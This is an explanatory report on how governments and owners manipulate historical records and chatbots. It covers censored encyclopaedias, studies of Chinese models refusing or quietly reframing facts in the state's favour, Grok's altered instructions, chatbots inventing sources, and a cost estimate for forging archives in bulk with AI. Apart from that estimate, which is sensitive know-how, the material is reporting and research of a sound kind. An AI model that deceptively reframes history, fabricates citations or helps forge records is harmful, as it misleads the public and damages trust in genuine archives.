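The US government has also removed data from its websites, for different reasons and with less success. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop promoting what he called gender ideology. On 29 January the government's personnel office gave them two days to take down material that promoted it. Agencies that had no time to review every page removed whole sections, including advice for doctors on HIV and contraception and data from a national survey of teenagers' health. Within days, the New York Times had counted more than 8,000 missing pages across government websites.

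Deleted datasets are harder to count. Data.gov, the government's main catalogue, listed 307,854 datasets on 21 January and 305,564 nine days later, a drop of 2,290. The drop does not measure how many datasets officials deliberately deleted, because the catalogue mostly contains links to files that agencies hold elsewhere, and an entry can vanish when an agency moves a file or merges two lists. New administrations also always change some websites.

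In *The Lancet* in July 2025, the legal scholar Janet Freilich and the physician Aaron Kesselheim compared 232 federal health datasets that agencies had changed since the inauguration with earlier copies in web archives. They found substantial alterations in 114. In 106 of those, agencies had replaced the word "gender" with "sex", and they had recorded the change in only 15 of the 114. A survey that asked people for their gender did not measure their sex, so a researcher who trusts the new label could misread the answers.

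Officials gave different reasons for other removals. The environmental agency took down EJScreen, a map that combined data on pollution, income and race, as part of the administration's campaign against diversity and environmental justice programmes. The White House budget office withdrew a database showing how it released money to agencies, arguing that it exposed confidential deliberations.

### Lawsuits and volunteer copies

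Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued over the removal of the health pages, and on 11 February 2025 Judge John Bates ordered the government to restore the pages its members used. In July he ruled that the removals had been unlawful, describing officials as "acting first and thinking later". Officials had not considered how much doctors relied on the pages. Some pages returned with a banner saying the administration rejected their content.

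Farmers and environmental groups sued the agriculture department for removing web pages on climate change, and the department agreed in May 2025 to restore them. Washington state's medical association reached a settlement covering more than a hundred health pages and datasets. The budget office lost its case because Congress had required it by law to publish its spending decisions, and the database was back online by August.

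In each of these cases, the plaintiffs could point to a law that limited what officials could remove, and the agencies obeyed the judges. A Russian family has no comparable remedy for the deleted petitions, because the courts themselves removed them from their websites. Even American courts act only when someone notices a loss and can show that it harms them, so a historian who might want an old dataset in ten years has a much weaker claim than a doctor who needs treatment guidelines now.

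Volunteers could save and republish federal data without waiting for a court order. Harvard Law School's library had been copying Data.gov since 2024, and in February 2025 it released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets, about 16 terabytes. The Internet Archive and its partners record federal websites at every change of president. Other groups rebuilt EJScreen from saved data and code. This work is easier in the United States than it would be elsewhere because federal works generally have no copyright, so anyone can republish them without permission. Freilich and Kesselheim also needed such copies to show what the altered datasets had originally contained.

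Saving a copy of a database does not keep it up to date. In May 2025 the federal weather agency stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. The scientist who had run it moved to Climate Central, a non-profit, and revived it there that autumn. In September the agriculture department announced the end of its annual report on hunger, calling it costly and politicized. The hunger report would be much harder to replace, because its figures come from a Census Bureau survey of tens of thousands of households.

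## State-controlled encyclopaedias and chatbots as sources of history

Closing a database mainly affects the few people who would have searched it. The Stasi archive, for example, has received about 7.5 million requests in more than thirty years. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, cite an estimate that Chinese-language Wikipedia lost around 3 million page views a day when China blocked it completely in May 2015. At that rate, the lost page views would exceed the archive's total requests within three days.

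Most people learn about the past from summaries, such as textbooks, encyclopaedia articles and, increasingly, chatbot answers. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which Wikipedia ranked sixth among sources of information about history, ahead of museum visits and college courses. A government that controls the summaries can leave its archives intact, because few readers will ever compare the two. Courts and historians can still use the archives, but most of the public will never see them.

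### Baidu Baike and Ruwiki

Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu, grew while China blocked its main competitor, Wikipedia. In 2019 it had 16 million entries, about sixteen times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Unlike Wikipedia, which publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous, Baidu reviews every edit before publication, makes editors register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on national leaders and the military. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries on the June Fourth movement, the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, and on Wu'erkaixi, one of its student leaders, the site returned an error. Without Baidu's internal lists, outsiders cannot tell how many other gaps are due to censorship.

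Blocking Wikipedia also made it worse for readers elsewhere. After an earlier block in 2005, even editors outside mainland China contributed less, because they had lost much of their audience.

Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Russia's Ruwiki in June 2023 as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Its editors altered some of the copied articles to comply with Russian law. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the Wikipedia versions they came from and found that more than 97% were identical. The editors had changed 33,664, or 1.75%, but those articles attracted 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, about eight times their share of the articles.

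About 44% of Ruwiki's changes concerned the war in Ukraine. Editors moved occupied towns into Russia, removed the words "invasion" and "war", and rewrote passages about sanctions. They changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine. More than half of Ruwiki's edits were made during weekday office hours, compared with 40% on Wikipedia. This suggests that Ruwiki uses paid staff, although the difference may arise because Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones.

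Nearly half of the changed articles in these figures differed only in things like tags, references or formatting. The study also covered only Ruwiki's first few months and left out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. Still, a copied encyclopaedia, like a retouched photograph, has the advantage that nearly everything in it matches the original. It is also much easier to alter than a printed work such as the Great Soviet Encyclopedia.

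### Four ways to shape a chatbot's answers

A government or owner can influence a chatbot through the text it is trained on, the tuning that follows, the filters on its answers and the documents it looks up. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that developers built many of these controls to prevent harm, but that the controls work equally well for censorship.

*Training text* has the deepest effect. If it never mentions a massacre, the model cannot describe the massacre unless somebody supplies the information later. Changing the text is expensive because the developer has to train the model again.

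*Later tuning* teaches a model how to respond, using example answers and ratings of its attempts. Developers use it to make models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and they can also use it to make a model avoid discussing a historical event. Tuning costs less than training from scratch, but other people can sometimes undo it.

*Filters* operate while the chatbot is in use. They include hidden instructions added to each conversation and separate programs that block answers. The chatbot's owner can change them easily without altering the model.

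Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so someone who fills the search results with false pages may be able to influence the answer without access to the model.

China's rules cover at least the first three. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarize the requirements in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects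 of political alignment*, published by the research institute CEIAS.

Ball and Hackemann describe how this reportedly works. A company prepares 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe. It also needs a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

### State media in the training text

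Yang and Roberts studied the effect of training text before chatbots became popular. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. One set of embeddings came from Baidu Baike and another from Chinese-language Wikipedia, both made with the same method. For a word *t*, such as "democracy", they calculated

s(t) = (average similarity of *t* to positive words) − (average similarity of *t* to negative words)

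One test used synonyms of stability and prosperity as positive words and synonyms of chaos and decline as negative words, a contrast common in Chinese propaganda. In the Baidu version, words about democracy scored half a standard deviation lower, and words about the Communist Party scored about one standard deviation higher. The names of historical events scored only slightly higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. That difference was larger, but still small, when the test used a more general list of positive and negative words.

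They then used both sets of embeddings in programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. The best programs were right about 83% of the time with Baidu's embeddings and 82% with Wikipedia's, so a developer checking only overall accuracy would not have noticed a problem. But the programs using Baidu's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Headlines about historical events showed no consistent difference. The study's design cannot separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two encyclopaedias.

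State-written text also reaches models that Chinese regulators do not control. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this text from public training data to commercial chatbots in six linked studies. The researchers searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents for long passages that matched newspaper articles scripted by the party or material from a party study app. About 3.1 million matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

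Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small American model, extra training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original called China an autocracy when asked in Chinese, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect.

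The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one produced in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models' answers in that language also tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, and all of these tests measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it described past events accurately.

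Newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory much more often than the models in the original study, although more capable models tend to memorize more text of every kind. The effect of language can also reverse. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models, and one DeepSeek model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ten questions are too few to establish a pattern, and Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, did most of the scoring alone.

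### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, including censored events and people. They usually asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

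Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, compared with 8% for BaiChuan, which refused to answer far more often than DeepSeek, and 6 to 10% for the American models tested.

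Chinese training data alone cannot easily explain the refusals, because the Chinese models also refused often in English. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Its lower refusal rate is consistent with an effect of regulation, but its academic origins could also explain it.

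Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for the political logic behind AI models' refusals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set in another country and 29% of those set in a fictional place. They also refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but at a much lower rate (23%).

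Counting refusals can mislead, because 23% of the answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels. These were requests for practical help, so the answers do not show how the models describe the past.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar shift over time in models that interpret images. They collected 21,708 answers from nine models, mostly about politically sensitive pictures. In some answers, tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square became a military parade and a detention centre in Xinjiang became a vocational school. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the government's version rose each time:

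| Qwen model | Open refusals | Answers favouring the official version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A check for typical refusal phrases would have caught only 4.6% of the answers favouring the official version. The newer models also wrote answers about four times as long, which gave them more room to include an official talking point. An AI model judged which answers favoured the government, a question on which human experts often disagreed. Yang and colleagues found that the AI missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts said favoured the government, so the true rates may be higher.

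### Pages written for chatbots to find

State media also has an advantage when chatbots search the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations that AI systems gave to users in 16 countries. When people asked in their national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled media received 16.7% of citations to domestic outlets in the local language but 6.0% in English. One likely reason is that state media is often free to read, while many commercial newspapers charge for access.

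Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English prompts did. Much of that difference is unsurprising, since a search in Russian finds Russian pages. The comparison between outlets with equal traffic is better evidence of a bias towards state media.

Researchers suspect that Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, is aimed at AI systems, because it republishes Russian state media in dozens of languages but has few human readers. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard had built its questions around those claims, and some of the questions asked the chatbot to write something misleading. Later that year, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported finding such claims in only about 5%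 of answers and links to the network in 8%. The links appeared mainly when there was little reliable reporting on the subject. If that is right, chatbots' accounts of obscure events are most at risk.

### Users who ask for a false history

A chatbot can also produce false history because a user asks for it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five mid-sized models on 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a known false or sanitized one. It asked each model about every event in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter and a museum label. With neutral wording, between 11% and 32% of the answers did not match the factual account. Asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a dam burst instead of describing the explosion of nuclear waste near Kyshtym.

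When the user explicitly requested the revisionist version, the rate rose to between 81% and 97%. The person who asks for a false account knows it is false, so the danger is to those who later read it in a textbook or on a label. Forging the source documents as well would take little extra effort. The exact rates are uncertain because other AI models judged the answers and no professional historians helped to compile the events, but the increase is too large for a few misjudged answers to explain.

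### Grokipedia

Private owners can shape a chatbot's account of history too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions, while Ball and Hackemann count the episode as deliberate promotion of Musk's agenda. Either way, one edit to the instructions changed what Grok told users worldwide.

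The next month Musk announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then train Grok on the result. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes, with about 885,000 articles. Many of them closely followed Wikipedia's text, which anyone may reuse. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot make them directly.

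Grokipedia's defenders argue that existing sources are already biased. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became a fierce critic of it, says that its rules on reliable sources shut out much of the conservative press. There is some evidence that Wikipedia has a political slant. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared its articles on American politics with those in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found that Wikipedia's leaned more towards the Democrats. They also found that the difference shrank as more people revised an article, which is a good argument for open editing.

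A model trained on biased sources will probably repeat their bias, as the defenders say, but Musk's plan would make it harder to discover whether the corrections are also biased. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, which allowed Trokhymovych and colleagues to measure what Ruwiki had changed. If xAI trains future models only on text that Grok has rewritten, those models will learn from any mistakes Grok introduced.

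Grokipedia is much less dangerous than Baidu Baike as long as readers can still open Wikipedia. Musk's influence over Grok also does not make all its history false. When the wording was neutral, a small version of Grok matched the factual account more often than the other four models Ortu and colleagues tested.

### Suppressed facts that models still contain

Censoring a chatbot's answers does not necessarily remove the facts from the model. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Chinese Qwen models 90 questions on censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. The researchers made truthful answers more common with methods that included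 training the models to be honest on unrelated subjects. They could also use a censored model to detect many of its own false answers.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a government can erase an event by controlling chatbots. Tuning seems to have taught these models to withhold facts that were still in their training text. Anyone who has downloaded such a model has a copy that its developer cannot take back, and may be able to recover some of what it suppresses. But no method eliminated false answers completely. Casademunt and colleagues also favoured questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused, so their results may overstate how much it retains on the most heavily censored subjects.

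Ordinary users gain little from this, because they see only the answer on the screen. The facts would also be much harder to recover if developers removed them from the training text, as Chinese rules encourage. A model's statement can help a historian decide what to look for, but it has no provenance, so a court would still need the document or the witness.

### Which does more harm, a refusal or a false answer?

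People who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. A refusal can even draw attention to the censorship, as when DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. A fluent false answer gives the reader no reason to look further. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) similarly distinguish "hard" censorship, which people notice, from "soft" censorship, which is difficult to detect. They regard the damage from hard censorship as more permanent, because it often deletes information. A chatbot's refusal deletes nothing, so that argument barely applies to it.

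The answer depends largely on how many people look elsewhere after a refusal. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask one of Pan and Xu's questions. BaiChuan would refuse about 600 of them and give 80 a completely wrong answer, while DeepSeek would refuse 360 and mislead 220. If a fraction *x* of those refused find the facts somewhere else, and nobody checks a false answer, the number left without the facts is

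BaiChuan: 600(1 − x) + 80

DeepSeek: 360(1 − x) + 220

The two models do equal harm when *x* is about 0.42. If a larger share of people find the answer elsewhere, BaiChuan does less harm, even though it refuses far more often. This calculation treats both published rates as shares of all answers and assumes that a false belief is no worse than ignorance. The second assumption favours DeepSeek, because people who have been misled may repeat what they were told.

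False answers are therefore the greater danger where other sources are easy to reach. In China *x* is probably low, because Baidu Baike has many of the same gaps and few people use the software needed to reach Wikipedia. Refusals could then leave more people uninformed than false answers do. Pan and Xu expect the main losers to be people who know little about the subject and ask out of curiosity, since those who ask about Tiananmen to test the chatbot usually know the answer already.

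## Forging and rewriting records in bulk with AI

Archived documents can still contradict a chatbot's false account of a massacre, unless the government rewrites them too. Soviet retouchers altered photographs one at a time, and rewriting a whole ministry's files by hand would have taken an enormous staff.

Suppose a regime wants to rewrite 10 million pages, about an eighth of the Guatemalan police archive. A clerk who produced ten convincing pages a day would need about 4,000 years, working 250 days a year. Four thousand clerks could finish in about a year, but each of them could later testify about it in court.

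A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At 1,000 tokens a page, the same job takes 10 billion tokens. AI companies charge by the million tokens, and in 2026 their prices for generated text run from under $1 for small models to $25 or more for the strongest. The bill in dollars is therefore

10,000 × (price per million tokens)

or $10,000 at the low price and $250,000 at the high one. The model also has to read the originals, but companies charge less for that. Even if the strongest model wrote five drafts of every page, the drafts would cost about $1.25 million, while 4,000 clerks on $10,000 a year would cost $40 million. A government could also run a freely available model on its own computers, so that no outside company saw what it was doing.

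### What a forger still has to get right

Cheap text does not make a believable archive, because the pages have to agree with one another. To hide a death under interrogation, a regime has to change the prison log, the ration list, the doctor's notes and the guard's claim for overtime that night. Suppose there are *m* mentions of the facts it wants to hide, and its software finds and corrects each one with probability *q*. If the errors are independent, the chance that no contradiction survives is

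q^m

With *q* = 0.999 and 100 mentions, this is about 90%. With 5,000 mentions, which a large massacre might easily leave, it is less than 1%. Genuine archives also contain honest mistakes, so one mismatch proves little. Investigators would look for mismatches that all concern the same people or the same week.

Paper is harder to forge in bulk than text. According to Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025), the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper accepted the forged Hitler diaries as genuine in 1983 because there were so many of them. Germany's Federal Archives exposed them within about two weeks, partly because the paper contained a whitener that manufacturers adopted only after the war. Quantity is now the easiest part of a forgery, but anyone forging ten million sheets would still need old paper, ink and typewriters to match. A regime could avoid that problem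 by scanning the archive and destroying the originals, as may have happened to the Soviet prisoners' cards in Russia.

Copies held abroad are the hardest obstacle for a forger. Someone who used software to alter the records in Guatemala City could not alter the scans at the University of Texas, and would have to persuade people that the Texas copies were the false ones.

Nobody has yet found a regime that has rewritten a whole archive with AI. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns that autocracies could use fabricated pictures to rewrite their own history and prepare people for war, but its examples come from hobbyists, who made fake photographs of a 2001 earthquake in the Pacific Northwest that never happened. The Indian historian Romila Thapar told Index on Censorship that she expects "massive forging of many documents". Anirudh Kanisetti, a younger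 historian of India, thinks the country's right wing has no reason to doctor primary sources yet, because the public takes little interest in them.

A successful rewrite would be difficult to detect, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred in countries with closed archives. But governments in those countries also have less need to rewrite records. A government that can refuse every request to see a file gains little from falsifying it, unless it expects to lose that power.

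A forger may also need only one document. In 1924, four days before a general election, the Daily Mail published a letter supposedly from the head of the Comintern to British communists. Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) note in *AI is Coming for the Past, too* that the letter may have cost Labour the election, and that an official investigation in the 1990s found it was most likely forged by Russian émigrés. AI would have let the forgers supply a file of supporting correspondence, though it would not have improved the letter itself much.

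### Whether anyone can tell

People are poor at recognizing AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and repeated attempts helped little. The test used deliberately difficult images, and people spent about seven seconds on each, so a careful examiner might do better. But the result is consistent with earlier work, including a large study in several countries, cited in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people often did no better than chance with images, audio or text.

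Experts can detect AI forgeries, but they can also mistake genuine texts for fakes. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), two experts read genuine Victorian prose mixed with passages by a language model. One recognized every generated passage, often because it was slightly clearer and more concrete than real Victorian writing. The other took 40% of the generated passages for genuine. He accepted one about parish life because it was "Boring as hell", although it contained stray asterisks that no Victorian printer would have set. Each expert also classed between 40 and 50% of the genuine texts as machine-made.

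Two readers are too few to establish a rate, but false alarms on a similar scale would make an archive unusable. Suppose 100 documents out of 10,000 are forged. An expert who catches all of them but also rejects 40% of the genuine ones will reject 4,060 documents, fewer than 3% of them forgeries. Such an expert could help a regime as much as a gullible one, by throwing out thousands of genuine records.

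*Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found that detectors for AI-generated images were much less accurate on documents than on ordinary scenes, even when the same generators produced both. The study also introduces a collection of 27,000 synthetic document images from 13 generation methods. The collection should help developers build better detectors, but forgers can also use it to find out which fakes escape detection.

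These poor results matter most for material that reaches the public without provenance, such as a scan on social media, because archivists do not judge a document by its appearance alone.

Even a fake that people distrust can mislead them. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, compared a deepfake (a fake made with machine learning) with a crudely edited video and a real video given a false context. All three showed the same politician and conveyed the same false message. People found the deepfake and the crude edit hardly credible, but both still left them with false beliefs, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. The crude edit needed no AI, which suggests that better technology is only part of the problem.

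### Invented pictures of the Holocaust

False historical images are already common, though most have no known connection to a government. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined TikTok and Instagram search results for the tag "history". They included photorealistic scenes of real events and first-person clips billed as showing what it was like to be there.

In January 2026 a group of German memorials and archives, including eight concentration camp memorials, published an open letter about AI-generated images of the Holocaust. Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes images of invented reunions between prisoners and their liberators and of crying children behind barbed wire. Some of the people who post them want advertising income, since the Holocaust reliably attracts clicks.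 Others want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, told CBS News that pictures of apparently well-fed prisoners, for example, suggest that conditions in the camps were not so bad.

Some fakes displace a real record. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, a Facebook page copied the Auschwitz Memorial's posts about named victims, reworded the text and replaced the archival photographs with AI-generated faces. The biographical facts were still true, so a relative searching for a victim's name could find an accurate life story with a fake portrait.

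The memorials asked platforms to remove distorting content without waiting for complaints and to let users report it as misinformation. They also asked platforms to cut off income to accounts that post it, label all AI-generated material and work with archives on detection. Germany's government also called on platforms to stop the images, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

The letter also warns that users increasingly doubt authentic documents. The memorials are well placed to notice this, but they give no figures for it. Wagner has seen the effects of Holocaust denial in some younger visitors, especially those from parts of rural eastern Germany where far-right ideas are strong. The images are probably one of several influences there.

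### Requests for files that never existed

Chatbots create a more mundane problem for libraries and archives by inventing sources. When Kanisetti asked Microsoft's Copilot for an essay on a medieval Indian regiment, it credited a real academic with a paper they had never written. He then asked for primary sources, and it misquoted them.

Kanisetti knew the field well enough to notice, but many people write to an archive and ask for the document. In late 2025 Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated that chatbots had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email, some of which cited invented manuscripts. Staff then have to search for a document and can never quite prove that it doesn't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives cover more than a century of wars, felt it had to tell researchers that a missing reference does not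 mean it is withholding information. These errors are accidental, but they lead the public to suspect honest archives of hiding things.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order can claim that someone cloned his voice. This can help him even if the judges do not believe him, because the prosecution may have to spend months and hire experts to prove that the recording is real.

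*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test of the idea, five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, then read a statement in which the politician called the story false. Some statements appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and others blamed political opponents.

Both kinds of statement raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that opposition to the politician fell from 44% to between 32 and 34%. Lying worked better than silence or an apology, but a plain denial did about as well in some comparisons. Lying mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents had some effect in one experiment. In another experiment,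 a fact-check eliminated the gain. The lies did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, so some participants may have wanted only an excuse to keep supporting the politician.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling real evidence fake can work against video too. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German online sample, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized.

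Much of that gap may come from the apology. A politician who apologizes confirms that he was drunk, which slurred speech alone does not prove, and the experiment had no comparison group that read no statement. The study's own analysis supports this explanation. The lie raised the leadership score by 1.22 points, but only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came through people's belief that someone had manipulated the video. The result still shows that viewers can be persuaded to doubt real footage of a politician they have never heard of. People who know the speaker may be harder to persuade.

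After a damaging recording spread online, the Sudanese politician Ardol said that AI had produced it and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the replies and found that most people rejected the claim. Many argued that no AI could have produced the inside jokes and local slang. Others did not trust him, and 23.4% of replies told him to stand by what he had said. The argument from slang will weaken as models improve, but people will still be able to judge a denial by the reputation of the person making it.

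Some cameras and phones can now add a digital signature to a recording to show where it came from. This protects signed recordings but may make unsigned ones easier to deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a question of probability. In simplified form, if *g* is the number of genuine recordings, *s* the share of them with signatures, and *f* the number of fakes, none of which has a signature, then the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine is

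g(1 − s) / [g(1 − s) + f]

and the dividend is one minus this. Take 90 genuine recordings and 10 fakes. If nobody signs anything, an unsigned recording has a 10% chance of being fake. If 80% of the genuine ones carry signatures, only 18 of them remain among the unsigned, and the chance rises to 10 in 28, or about 36%. The people who lose out include protesters with old phones and witnesses who strip identifying data from a file for their own safety.

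Shapiro and Mattmann expect the same thing to happen to old records, since nobody could have marked a photograph in 1975. That doesn't strictly follow, because a careful judge would compare an unsigned document from 1975 only with others from 1975, and all of them are unsigned. But someone scrolling through a phone may not make that distinction, and a politician accused on the basis of old files would have good reason to encourage the confusion.

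### Fewer copies to compare with

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, often holds the independent copy of a web page that could refute a false denial. Its Wayback Machine shows pages as they looked on earlier dates. Copies like these revealed the unannounced changes to American health datasets in 2025. The collection passed one trillion pages that October, when the Archive had an annual income of about $27 million, according to *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026).

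Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab found 382 news sites blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers (the programs that collect pages) in May 2026, over 50% more than in January, according to heise's *Fighting AI training*. Most were local and regional American papers owned by five large groups, but the list also included Le Monde and El País. The Wayback Machine has also stopped showing pages it had already saved from some papers, including the Des Moines Register, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

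Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the archive in major AI training sets. The archive is therefore too dismissive when it calls the fear unfounded, citing a Nieman reporter's finding that no publisher could name a company that had done this. But AI does not explain every publisher's decision to block the archive. The New York Times was already blocking one of its crawlers in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The digital-rights group EFF argues that publishers should settle their dispute with AI companies in court and leave non-profit archivists out of it.

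The blocks matter because a newspaper controls its own website. A later owner, or a government pressuring the owner, can change an old article, and without an archived copy, readers will have nothing to compare it with. The Wayback Machine was an incomplete backup even before the blocks. The Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of the web pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared, and the archive estimates that it saved roughly 15% of those.

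Social media companies have closed off their data as well. Twitter, now X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and its replacement excludes most newsrooms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Without this access, outsiders find it much harder to show that a network of accounts spread a forged document, or that a platform removed thousands of genuine posts.

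Web archives are also vulnerable to attack. In October 2024, attackers stole details of 31 million user accounts from the Internet Archive and forced it offline for days, though they do not seem to have altered the saved pages.

The operator of another service, archive.today, did alter saved pages. In January 2026, the site began using its visitors' computers to flood a small blog with traffic. In February, Wikipedia editors discovered that someone running the site had also replaced an alias of the operator with the blogger's name in some saved pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the editors decided within days to remove the site's links, of which English Wikipedia had almost 700,000. Some objected that many pages survived nowhere else. The known changes were few and petty, but one person with a grudge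 could edit evidence that hundreds of thousands of citations relied on, and an intelligence service could make the same kind of change more carefully.

### What investigators can do with the same tools

Historians pay the same low price per token as forgers. A model can transcribe handwriting and translate reports, and having it read text costs less than having it write text. The Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution, use AI to catalogue documents, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, uses it to identify victims whose names nobody had recorded.

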